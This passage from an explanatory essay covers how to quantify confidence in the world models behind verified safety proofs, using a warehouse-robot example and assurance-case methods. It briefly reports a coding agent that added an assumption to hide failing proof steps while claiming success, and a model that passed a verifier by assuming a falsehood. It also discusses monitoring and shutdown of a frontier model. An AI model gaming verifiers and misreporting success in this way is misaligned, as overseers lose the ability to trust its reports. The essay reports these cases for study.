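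The main condition, according to Lützow and colleagues, is that the recorded runs must be random samples of the conditions in which people will later use the model. The guarantee therefore lapses when those conditions change. If engineers design the tests, the guarantee applies to runs designed in the same way, not to ordinary operation.

### When the true system is outside the family

Similarly, Haesaert and colleagues' Bayesian calculation is valid only if some member of the family is the true model. In the warehouse, every member has a single slip rate, θ, and each braking is an independent trial. If the robots never slip on dry concrete but nearly always slip on the strip by the loading doors when it rains, no value of θ describes them. Two hundred dry trials will still produce 98.3%, but that figure will be meaningless because the robots don't have a single slip rate.

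Let *q* be the probability that the true system lies outside the family in a way that makes the collision claim false. The total doubt is then

doubt = *q* + (1 − *q*) × (doubt within the family).

If *q* is 3.3% and the doubt within the family is 1.7%, the total is about 5%, which is one way to arrive at the warehouse figure. More braking trials reduce only the doubt within the family. After 455 trials without a slip, that doubt would be 0.01%, but the total would still be 3.3%.

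The modellers can reduce *q* by enlarging the family, for example by giving wet and dry floors separate slip rates. They then need trials on wet floors, and the proof has to cover more cases. But even a very large family contains only possibilities that somebody thought of, and the data used to fit its parameters can't measure *q*.

### Faults in systems that came with proofs

Formally verified software can help us estimate how often the assumptions behind a proof about a world model turn out to be false, because it too combines a correct proof with assumptions about its surroundings. It is a closer comparison than the general error rates that Ord and colleagues collected from medicine and science.

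*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months for bugs in three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The search found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

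The shim bugs closely resemble errors in a world model. One server was written as if a single read from the network always returned a client's whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another relied on an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can duplicate or lose them, so a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In both cases the proof was fine, but the network behaved in a way the developers had not allowed for.

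More recent audits have found much the same pattern. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes 105 million automated test runs on a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. They also found a way to crash an unverified part of the program.

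Cryptographic software has a longer record. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of use of HACL\*, a library generated from 245,000 lines of verified code. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan, whose company helps maintain a newer library called libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) disputes this. It lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, and places four of them in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Both papers put most of the faults outside the verified part.

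| Study | Faults found | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 16 | 11 in connecting code, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| kirancodes.me | 2 | 1 in the language runtime, 1 in unverified code |
| Kobeissi | 13 | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs |

The tools that produce and check proofs also have faults. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports errors in five solvers and three proof checkers that could make them accept something false. One solver ignored commands to withdraw an assumption, so its proofs were valid but refuted a set of statements that the user had never asserted together. Philipp's remedy for faulty tools is to have verified checkers confirm every answer. Philipp concludes that the specifications are "the remaining risk", and found mistakes even in published standards. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in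 *Vero*, also found errors in specifications and reference code that had survived manual review. They did this by letting AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. The same method would catch a world model that contradicts itself, but would miss a false one that is consistent.

These studies are good evidence of where to look for faults, but much weaker evidence of how often a proof's assumptions fail. Researchers look for bugs in systems where they expect to find some, and nobody publishes a count of the verified systems that have none. All three systems in the 2017 study had at least one fault. An assessor who took that result at face value and started from a uniform prior would put the chance of a fault in the next system at 80%. That is far too high for most purposes, because the three were research prototypes and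 five of the eleven shim bugs only crashed a server, which would not have falsified a claim that the servers never return a wrong answer. Still, someone who puts the chance that a warehouse model is wrong at 5% should be able to explain why it is a sixteenth of that figure.

### Choosing a record to compare with

The history of physics can help estimate the chance that an otherwise sound model contains a wrong number. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a 1986 paper by Henrion and Fischhoff, compared the error ranges that physicists had published for quantities such as the speed of light with later, better values. The later values fell outside the ranges more often than they should have. In 1994 Alexander Shlyakhter found the same overconfidence in other measurements and forecasts, and proposed that analysts assume roughly exponential tails instead of the thin tails of the normal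 distribution. An error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 1,200 under a two-sided exponential distribution with the same standard deviation. If the warehouse modellers set the edge of their braking range at five standard deviations and assumed a normal distribution, they could underestimate the chance of leaving that range by a factor of more than 1,000.

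The chance that the model is wrong also depends on how mature its underlying theory is. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The physics of braking is as well understood as modern bridges are, but our understanding of how warehouse staff behave around robots is closer to that of bridges in the 1870s.

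The most relevant evidence would be the same team's track record with the same kind of model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this with weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, one can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes the forecasting process, and it holds only if the process and the weather stay much the same.

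Few teams have built enough world models to estimate this chance from their track record. With a uniform prior, if a team has built *k* comparable models and none was inadequate, the probability that the next one is inadequate is 1/(*k* + 2). Lowering that probability to 5% on this evidence alone would take 18 successes in a row. Lowering it to 0.01%, the level the warehouse would need under the worst-case rule, would take 9,998. The team would also have to know that its earlier models were adequate. People would soon notice a collision rate of 1 in 100 shifts, but a building with a rate of 1 in 100,000 may run for decades without anyone learning that the proved bound was false.

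### Testing the model in new conditions

A team without a long record can create a short one by predicting what will happen in conditions it did not use to build the model, and then checking. The choice of conditions matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the team collects data on ten types of floor and sets aside a random tenth of all the runs for testing. Every type of floor will appear in both sets, so the test will only show whether the model works on the types used to build it. To find out whether it works on a new type, the team can instead set aside all the runs on one type of floor.

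They can repeat this for each of the ten floors. If the model passes every time, that counts as ten successes, even if the tests took thousands of runs. With a uniform prior, the chance of failure on an eleventh type of floor is 1 in 12, or about 8%. This assumes the eleventh floor is a random draw from the same population as the others, which is optimistic if the company tested the floors that were easiest to reach. But a failed prediction doesn't always threaten the safety claim, so 8% may overstate the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters.

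Some conditions do not exist until the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once the drivers are used to them. Warehouse staff may likewise learn that the robots always stop, and start walking in front of them. A model fitted to people's behaviour before the robots arrived would not predict this, however well it predicted the earlier behaviour. Installing the robots changes the conditions, and Zou argues that good prediction is not enough in such cases.

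### Asking experts

Somebody has to judge whatever the records and tests leave open. The usual precaution is to ask several people and structure how they answer. In the Delphi method, panel members give estimates separately, read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them, and then estimate again. This stops the most senior member from deciding the estimate for everyone, but it doesn't show that the panel's estimates are accurate.

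Roger Cooke's "classical model" of expert judgement tests how well experts judge their own uncertainty. The experts also answer questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. They give a range for each answer, and the organisers check how often the ranges contain the true answer. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that used this method in 2017. Most individual experts did badly, typically because their ranges were too narrow, but combined estimates that gave more weight to experts who scored well on the test questions did better than simple averages. For the warehouse, the test questions could be about next week's measurements, such as the longest braking distance on a newly cleaned floor or the number of times a sensor loses sight of a person.

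A good score on such questions is encouraging, but an engineer may be excellent at predicting braking distances and have no special ability to judge how likely it is that the model has left something out. Nobody can check a 3.3% estimate of that kind against a single warehouse. It is probably better to ask the experts for specific ways the model could fail and the probability of each, because the answers can at least lead to tests. For example, an assessor might ask them to suppose that a robot has hit somebody six months from now and to explain what the model had missed.

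Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel made up only of language models, to make confidence estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. They still found it challenging to put numbers on confidence, though they thought the attempt improved the safety case. A reproducible estimate is useful when a company and a regulator disagree about it, but it can still be wrong. The panel members may also share blind spots. If a model doesn't account for wet floors, adding more copies of it to the panel won't fix the omission. Philipp makes this point about AI reviewers from one model family. They worked separately and could not see each other's output, but that does not make their errors independent.

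### How bad an inadequate model would be

The second input is the risk per shift if the model is inadequate, which is 1% in the warehouse. It is an average over all the ways in which the model could be inadequate, and these can differ enormously. The assessor therefore has to list them and estimate a probability and a risk for each. The following invented breakdown agrees with the warehouse figures:

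| How the model is wrong | Probability | Collision risk per shift if so | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slip rate is a little above 2% | 1.7% | 0.001% | 0.0000002 |
| Dust makes the sensors miss people more often | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.0001 |
| Robots cannot stop on the wet strip | 0.8% | 5% | 0.0004 |
| Total | 5% | 1% (average) | 0.0005 |

The assessor can estimate each risk by multiplying how often a hazard occurs by the chance that it causes a collision. If a person is in a robot's way on the wet strip once in 20 shifts, and the robot cannot stop, the risk is 5% per shift. If dust is thick on 1 shift in 25, and 1 in 10 of those shifts ends in a collision, the risk is 0.4%. Both estimates can draw on site logs and on accident records from other warehouses, so the assessor doesn't have to guess the 1% as a whole.

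An error inside the family tends to be mild. After 200 trials without a slip, if the slip rate is above 2%, its expected value is only about 2.5%, so the collision risk is probably not far above the proved bound. Errors outside the family have no such limit. In this breakdown, the slip rate accounts for a third of the doubt but almost none of the risk, while the wet strip accounts for less than a sixth of the doubt and 80% of the risk. Hundreds of extra braking trials on dry concrete would reduce the doubt but barely change the risk. Keeping the robots off the strip would cut the total risk from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 10,000, which is almost exactly the target.

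A verified planner can be riskier than an unverified one if its world model is faulty, so the unverified planner's risk can't be used as a ceiling. In the warehouse, the verified planner's risk is 1% per shift, twice the unverified planner's 0.5%. This can happen because the verified planner chose its routes and speeds to satisfy the model, and so relies on the model's errors in a way that a cruder planner would not.

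### Why the chosen plan may be worse than a typical one

Decision analysts call one version of this problem the optimizer's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in 2006. Suppose that a company scores several options, and that each score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The company picks the option with the highest score. On average, that option will turn out worse than its score, for the following reason:

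1. Call the chosen option C and the option that is really best B.
2. C's score is at least as high as B's, or the company would have chosen B.
3. C's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best.
4. C's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's score exceeds B's true value.
5. B's score is right on average, so the average overstatement for C is zero or more. It is above zero whenever errors in the scores can change the choice.

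The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 2.5 with a hundred.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects plans has the same problem. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 fast routes through the warehouse, only 100 of which are actually safe. The world model represents all the safe routes correctly and makes only 1% of the dangerous ones, or 99 routes, look safe. A verifier that checks routes against this model without error accepts 199 routes, 99 of them dangerous. The model classifies 99% of all the routes correctly but only about half of the accepted ones. If the planner takes the fastest accepted route, the odds may be worse still, since a route is often fast because it doesn't avoid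 a real hazard.

*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program trained to dodge fireballs in a video game. The program practised only inside a learned model of the game, where it found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. With the model at its most predictable setting, the program scored about 2,100 in the model and about 190 in the real game, which was no better than random play. Researchers who train programs this way call this problem model exploitation.

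AI systems that write proofs have started to exploit gaps in the proof process. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that added an assumption to suppress failing proof steps and still reported success. In an academic project, a language model learned to pass the verifier by assuming a falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. Ye and colleagues' grader rejects proofs that depend on axioms the agent has introduced. A filter can often close such gaps, but building an equivalent filter for a world model would require knowing where the model is wrong.

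The assessor therefore has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about the plan that the robots will follow. Suppose that only two of the 200 braking trials took place on the strip by the loading doors, because the engineers tested a random selection of places. The shortest route crosses the strip, so the planner sends every robot that way. If the slip rate there is unrelated to the rate elsewhere, only those two trials are relevant, and confidence that the slip rate is at most 2% falls from 98.3% to about 6%.

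### Reducing the selection effect

Defenders of model-relative proofs have a good reply, which is to make the model pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a sound overapproximation wherever feasible. If the modellers achieve one, no dangerous plan can look safe in the model, so selection does no harm however hard the planner searched. In the route example, the accepted set would lose the 99 dangerous routes and probably some of the safe ones.

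The video game supports the reply to some extent. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, the program could no longer rely on the monsters' odd behaviour. At the best setting it scored about 900 in the model and about 1,100 in the real game, but too much randomness made the program worse again. A pessimistic model of the warehouse has a similar drawback. Robots that must allow for every conceivable movement may hardly move at all, and the company will want to make the model less pessimistic until they do move. The errors that remain are also the ones a strong search is most likely to find. Pessimism reduces the number of such errors, but the assessor still has to estimate the chance that one is left.

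Searching fewer options reduces the overestimate only slowly. In the example with normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by about 4.9 standard deviations with a million options and by 2.5 with a hundred, so the company would have to give up 99.99% of the options to halve the effect. Restricting the search to certain kinds of plan, such as routes and speeds that people have already used safely, helps more because the model's errors there have had a chance to show up.

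The most direct remedy is to choose the plan with one set of data and judge it with another. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) does this for systems whose surroundings vary from one site to the next. It computes a policy from a training set of environments, tests it on a separate verification set, and bounds the risk that the policy will fall short of its guaranteed performance in a new environment. In the warehouse, the engineers would let the planner choose its routes and speeds, then run new braking trials on those routes at those speeds, in both rain and dry weather. If the planner fails and the engineers adjust it until it passes the same trials, those trials have helped choose the plan, and the engineers need new ones before they can trust the result.

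## Carrying confidence through an assurance case

In the warehouse case, the 5% doubt is about one premise, that the world model is adequate. The company has to decide whether to accept a broader claim, that the probability of a robot hitting a person is at most 1 in 10,000 per shift. That claim also depends on the proof checker, the measurements behind the model and the engineers who made them. The assessor has to work out how confident to be in this top-level claim, given the doubts about the model and everything else it depends on.

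Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for carrying confidence through an assurance case. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and only then assigns probabilities. The order matters because the probabilities can be calculated even when the argument is bad.

### Placing the proof in the case

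An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree. Each step supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims, and many steps also have a sideclaim. Evidence enters at the bottom in two stages: one claim states what somebody measured, and the next states what the measurement means. In the warehouse case, the branch that contains the proof could run like this:

1. The evidence is the log of the proof checker's run.
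2. The log shows that the checker accepted a proof of the collision bound for the version of the planner that the robots use.
3. The planner's collision probability *in the world model* is therefore at most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift. The sideclaim is that the checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. The collision probability *in the warehouse* is therefore at most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift. The sideclaim is that the world model is adequate.
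5. The collision probability in the warehouse is therefore at most 1 in 10,000 per shift, which is the top-level claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep conditions such as the fidelity of a model separate from ordinary premises because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. Logically, an assessor could also treat the adequacy of the model as an ordinary premise. Almost all of the doubt in the warehouse case arises at step 4. The sideclaim there needs its own argument, with the braking trials and sensor tests as evidence.

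A test is good evidence for the sideclaim only if an inadequate model would probably fail it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking this with measures such as log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], which compares the chance of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true with the chance if C is false. Suppose an adequate model passes some test 99% of the time and an inadequate one passes it 90% of the time. A pass would raise an assessor's confidence that the model is adequate from 95% to only 95.4%. If an inadequate model passed 10% of the time, a pass would raise that confidence from 95% to 99.5%.

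### Checking soundness and looking for defeaters

An argument is sound if each parent claim follows from the claims below it and those claims are credible. For example, it is unsound to argue that a planner is safe in the warehouse because it is safe in the model and the robots passed 200 braking trials, since those trials provide no evidence about sensors or people. Adding the sideclaim that the model is adequate makes the step valid and makes clear that the trials support only part of that sideclaim.

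Barrett and colleagues warn of two subtler faults, equivocation and circularity. An assurance case would equivocate if "collision" meant contact with the robot's body in the specification but also included contact with its load in the top-level claim. It would be circular if engineers tested the world model against data from a simulator built on the same assumptions.

The assessor then looks for defeaters, of which Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

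- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a robot sliding 2 metres further than the model allows.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The instrument that measured braking distance may have been out of calibration.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The measurements may be accurate, but if they all come from dry concrete, they don't support a claim about the whole floor.

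While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The assessor can refute the defeater, or the company can change the robots or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies. If some concern remains, the assessor must show that its risk is negligible.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which makes them poor at finding defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers whose job is to find faults, first within the team, then elsewhere in the organisation, and finally outside it. They cite an external review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident. One of the people involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

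Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. That probably depends on whether the original figure already took the defeater into account. If the 5% doubt about the warehouse included the chance that dust blinds the sensors, then showing that they work in dust should reduce it. If nobody had thought of dust, the 5% was too low, and showing that the sensors work in dust only makes it reasonable.

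### Why confidence in the model multiplies the result

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the calculation with a single step from software testing. The subclaim is that the tests exercised the program to a specified degree. The parent claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run. The sideclaim is that engineers measured the tests' coverage on the code the computer actually executes. If an assessor has 80% confidence in the subclaim and 90% in the sideclaim, and discounts the inference itself by a factor of 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is

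0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The multiplication follows from the logic of the step. The sideclaim states that if it holds, the subclaim implies the parent claim. The parent claim therefore follows when the subclaim and the sideclaim are both true, and the probability of that is

P(subclaim and sideclaim) = P(subclaim | sideclaim) × P(sideclaim).

The subclaim is usually no more or less likely to be true when the sideclaim holds, so the first factor is the confidence in the subclaim. This is especially plausible for a proof, because its validity does not depend on how slippery the warehouse floor is.

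With complete confidence in the proof and no discount for the inference, the warehouse calculation gives 1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. With 99.9% confidence in the proof, it gives 0.949.

Strictly, the product is a lower limit, because a parent claim can be true even when its sideclaim is false. This makes no difference at step 4 of the warehouse case, where an inadequate model by definition makes the proved claim false. But it matters for the top-level claim, which is a hundred times weaker. Of the 5% doubt, 1.7 percentage points came from the possibility that the slip rate is slightly above the range the proof covers, with a collision risk of only 1 in 100,000 per shift. Such a slip rate would falsify the proved bound but still meet the target, so confidence in the top-level claim is 96.7%, not 95%.

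### Combining assumptions that must all hold

A world model contains many assumptions, and an assessor will usually judge them one at a time. The sideclaim then becomes a parent claim with several subclaims, and the assessor needs a rule for combining them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several rules on an example with three subclaims, held with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
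|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All subclaims must hold; they may depend on each other in any way |
| Product of confidences | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All must hold; they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must hold; each confidence assumes that the earlier subclaims are true |
| Weighted partition | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers a separate share of the possible problems |

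With equal weights, the partition rule gives the average, 0.85. Another rule, for separate arguments that each support the same claim, multiplies the doubts and gives 0.997.

The conditional chain is always correct for assumptions that must all be true, because it is the definition of their joint probability. In the example, confidence in the second subclaim rises from 0.85 to 0.89 if the first holds, and confidence in the third rises from 0.8 to 0.95 if the first two hold. An assessor who can't estimate these conditional figures can use the product if the assumptions are independent, or the sum of doubts if nobody knows how they are related.

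The weighted partition is the wrong rule for finding the probability that three assumptions are all true. That probability cannot be 0.865 when one of the assumptions has only a 0.8 chance of being true. The rule makes sense when 0.9 means that the evidence has removed 90% of the concern about one group of possible problems, and each weight is that group's share of the total concern. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a case with two hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%. Confidence of 99% in the sideclaim that these groups are separate and complete reduces it to 89.6%. But if an assessor uses 90% to mean a 90% chance that an assumption is true, averaging will hide the weakest assumption.

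Suppose the proof about the warehouse model depends on three assumptions: the slip rate is at most 2%, the sensors work as specified even in dust, and the robots can stop on the wet strip. The doubts about them are 1.7%, 2.5% and 0.8% respectively.

- The sum of doubts gives 95% confidence that all three hold. This is exact if no two of the assumptions can fail together.
- If the assumptions are independent, the product gives 95.08%.
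- If the other two can fail only when the sensor assumption also fails, confidence is 97.5%, the highest value these doubts allow.

When the doubts are this small, the choice between the sum and the product matters little compared with the number of assumptions. An assessor who is 99% confident in each of 40 independent assumptions is only 67% confident that all of them hold, and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of 60%.

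This seems to penalise teams for being thorough, because each assumption they write down lowers the result. Barrett and colleagues regard that as a limitation of both the product and the sum, and note that Bloomfield and Rushby allow an upward adjustment for arguments that take smaller, better-justified steps. However, an assessor who leaves an assumption about a world model off the list still relies on it, and has in effect given it 100% confidence. If the list splits an old assumption into ten parts, the original doubt should be divided among the parts, and a conditional chain will then give the same result as before.

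### The cyber-misuse example

Barrett and colleagues tried these calculations on part of a safety case for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. The case argues that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the case relies partly on a quick response: the developer will detect any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this, each with its own evidence and sideclaim:

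| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Barrett and colleagues made up all the inputs to show how the method works. Multiplying the three results gives about 22%. They also assigned 80% confidence to a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay, which reduced the product to 17%. The sum of doubts gives zero, because the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to more than 100%. This means that, without information about how the subclaims are related, these confidences guarantee no minimum level of confidence in the seven-day claim. It does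 not mean that the claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exactly right here because each subclaim describes what happens after the previous activity has succeeded, so the three confidences form a conditional chain. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the numbers must also be conditional. The 56% would have to be the chance of a timely shutdown given prompt detection and a prompt update. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might serve all three activities, in which case success at one would make success at the next more likely.

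They also calculated that each of this fragment's seven inputs would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the top-level claim. A complete safety case would contain many more inputs. It is hard to imagine having 99.3% confidence in claims about how executives will behave under commercial pressure.

The fragment also had unresolved defeaters. Attackers have sometimes used new methods for weeks before anyone noticed, and managers may ignore the shutdown procedure to keep a profitable system online. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate the probability of similar defeaters. The estimates were 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. Anyone applying Assurance 2.0 strictly would have stopped here, without calculating confidence in the top-level claim.

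The calculation was still useful for deciding which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues assumed that refuting the defeater about detection would raise the 0.6 to 0.85, which would lift the overall figure from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater about shutdown would raise the 0.8 to 0.9 and lift the overall figure only to 20%. Such comparisons are easier to trust than the 17%, because an input shared by all the options affects them equally.

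### One cause of doubt in several places

A single mistake can affect many branches of a tree diagram, even though each piece of evidence has its own branch. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes engineers who issued a safety case and then discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which made every result from that equipment doubtful.

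To find such weak points in advance, they took an example safety case for a train-control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and labelled the evidence with the people and equipment involved. Their program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer had approved less than three hours after receiving it. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and when the program reduced confidence in all of her approvals, confidence in the top-level claim dropped by about 68%.

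When assumptions must all hold and share a cause, multiplying the confidence in each gives too low a figure. If two assumptions each have 95% confidence, and both are true exactly when one engineer's measurements are correct, confidence in the pair is 95%, while multiplying gives about 90%. But that 95% depends entirely on one engineer, and checking that engineer's work may be the easiest way to learn whether the model is adequate.

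Where the dependencies are more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, engineers write a program and design its tests from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make the program wrong and stop the tests from revealing the error. With the probabilities they chose, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. If engineers first have to show that the specification is testable, this falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", but the structure is realistic. If engineers forget the wet strip when they write the warehouse model, they will probably forget it when they plan the braking trials too.

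### Do the calculations give sensible answers?

Researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve in a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which they followed with a journal article in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced each method's own example and then changed the inputs to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. The other three could not be tested this way because they came without a suitable example.

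The most striking case concerned an argument that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. The method, by Zhao and colleagues, started with 85% confidence that the list was complete:

| Confidence in the hazard list | Zhao and colleagues' method | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

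With Zhao and colleagues' method, someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would still have 86% confidence that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim. The last column shows their result, which multiplies 90% confidence in the other claims by confidence in the sideclaim. They add that they would never calculate the bottom row, because an assessor would already have rejected an argument with such a weak sideclaim as unsound.

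The three results in the middle column lie on a straight line, as expected from a Bayesian network, which averages over the case where the list is complete and the case where it isn't. The figures imply that its inputs were about 90% confidence in safety in the first case and about 86% in the second. Averaging is sound, and the two-case risk formula does it too, but the 86% had no justification. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) traces the implausible results of network methods to this kind of input. People can rarely estimate how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false, so the paper's method leaves out the chance that the conclusion holds anyway and calculates only a lower limit on belief. The method gave sensible answers to Graydon and Holloway's test cases.

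Graydon and Holloway also showed that some methods can hide a weak claim among strong ones. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, their average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak subclaim is still at 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because ten smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole. They also rely on the soundness check to catch a very weak subclaim before anyone calculates an average. The check should catch a subclaim at 5%, but it is less certain to catch one at 70%, which a generous assessor might accept as true. The rules for assumptions that must all hold avoid this problem, because their result cannot exceed the confidence in the weakest assumption.

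Bloomfield and Rushby have a good answer to the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was the lack of evidence that any of these methods gives trustworthy results in practice. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and they considered both too weak to support decisions about deploying critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial of their own method. Until someone runs one, an assessor can reasonably use the calculations to compare arguments and find weak points, but should not treat a result of 95% as a measurement.

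### Separating ignorance from disbelief

Dempster–Shafer theory, which several of the twelve methods used, lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For the warehouse model, an assessor might assign 70% to "adequate", 5% to "inadequate" and 25% to "could be either". Belief in adequacy is then 70%, and its plausibility is 95%, which is 100% minus the 5% belief in inadequacy. The gap between them shows how much the assessor doesn't know, which a single figure of 95% would leave out. Combining evidence from several sources is harder. Dempster's original rule requires the sources to be independent and rescales the result when they conflict, which can produce strange answers, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory a poor fit for the interior of an assurance case, where the steps are logical inferences. An assessor can still report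 a range such as 70% to 95% without using a combination rule, and can run the risk calculation at both ends.

### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 safety practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, five had no opinion or an unclear one, and one was positive, having used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. The sceptics doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to single values, or that the results would be trustworthy.

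These opinions matter because a regulator who distrusts a number will not act on it, but they are not evidence that the number is wrong. In the survey that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, 13 of 21 experts agreed that a proposed method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway objected that nobody knew whether the experts could judge this, and the same objection applies to negative opinions.

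Confidence stated in words can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which contributed to its failure. As an example of misplaced trust in numbers, they cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. An assessor can avoid both mistakes by stating the number together with the reasons for it.

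### Confidence and risk can diverge

In the breakdown of the 5% doubt, the likeliest problem was not the most dangerous one, so even a well-founded confidence figure is a poor guide to which doubt the company should tackle first. The warehouse assessor has 96.7% confidence in the top-level claim. The remaining 3.3% consists of 2.5% for dust and 0.8% for the wet strip. The company could work on either:

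| Action | Confidence in the top-level claim | Collision risk per shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | about 0.0005 |
| Fix the sensors' problem with dust | 99.2% | about 0.0004 |
| Keep the robots off the wet strip | 97.5% | about 0.0001 |

Fixing the sensors does three times as much for confidence, but closing the strip does four times as much to reduce the risk.

Assurance 2.0 takes harm into account, but not in the confidence calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby require the assessor to judge the risk from every concern that remains after the search for defeaters. If the risk from any one concern exceeds the acceptable level, the assessor must treat that concern as a defeater. Many small concerns may also be unacceptable together, even if each is tolerable alone. The wet strip contributes 0.0004 per shift, four times the target for the whole warehouse. The company would therefore have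 to close the strip, or show that the robots can stop on it, before anyone calculated the case's overall confidence, even though the assessor thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the robots cannot stop there.

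## Adding a second line of argument

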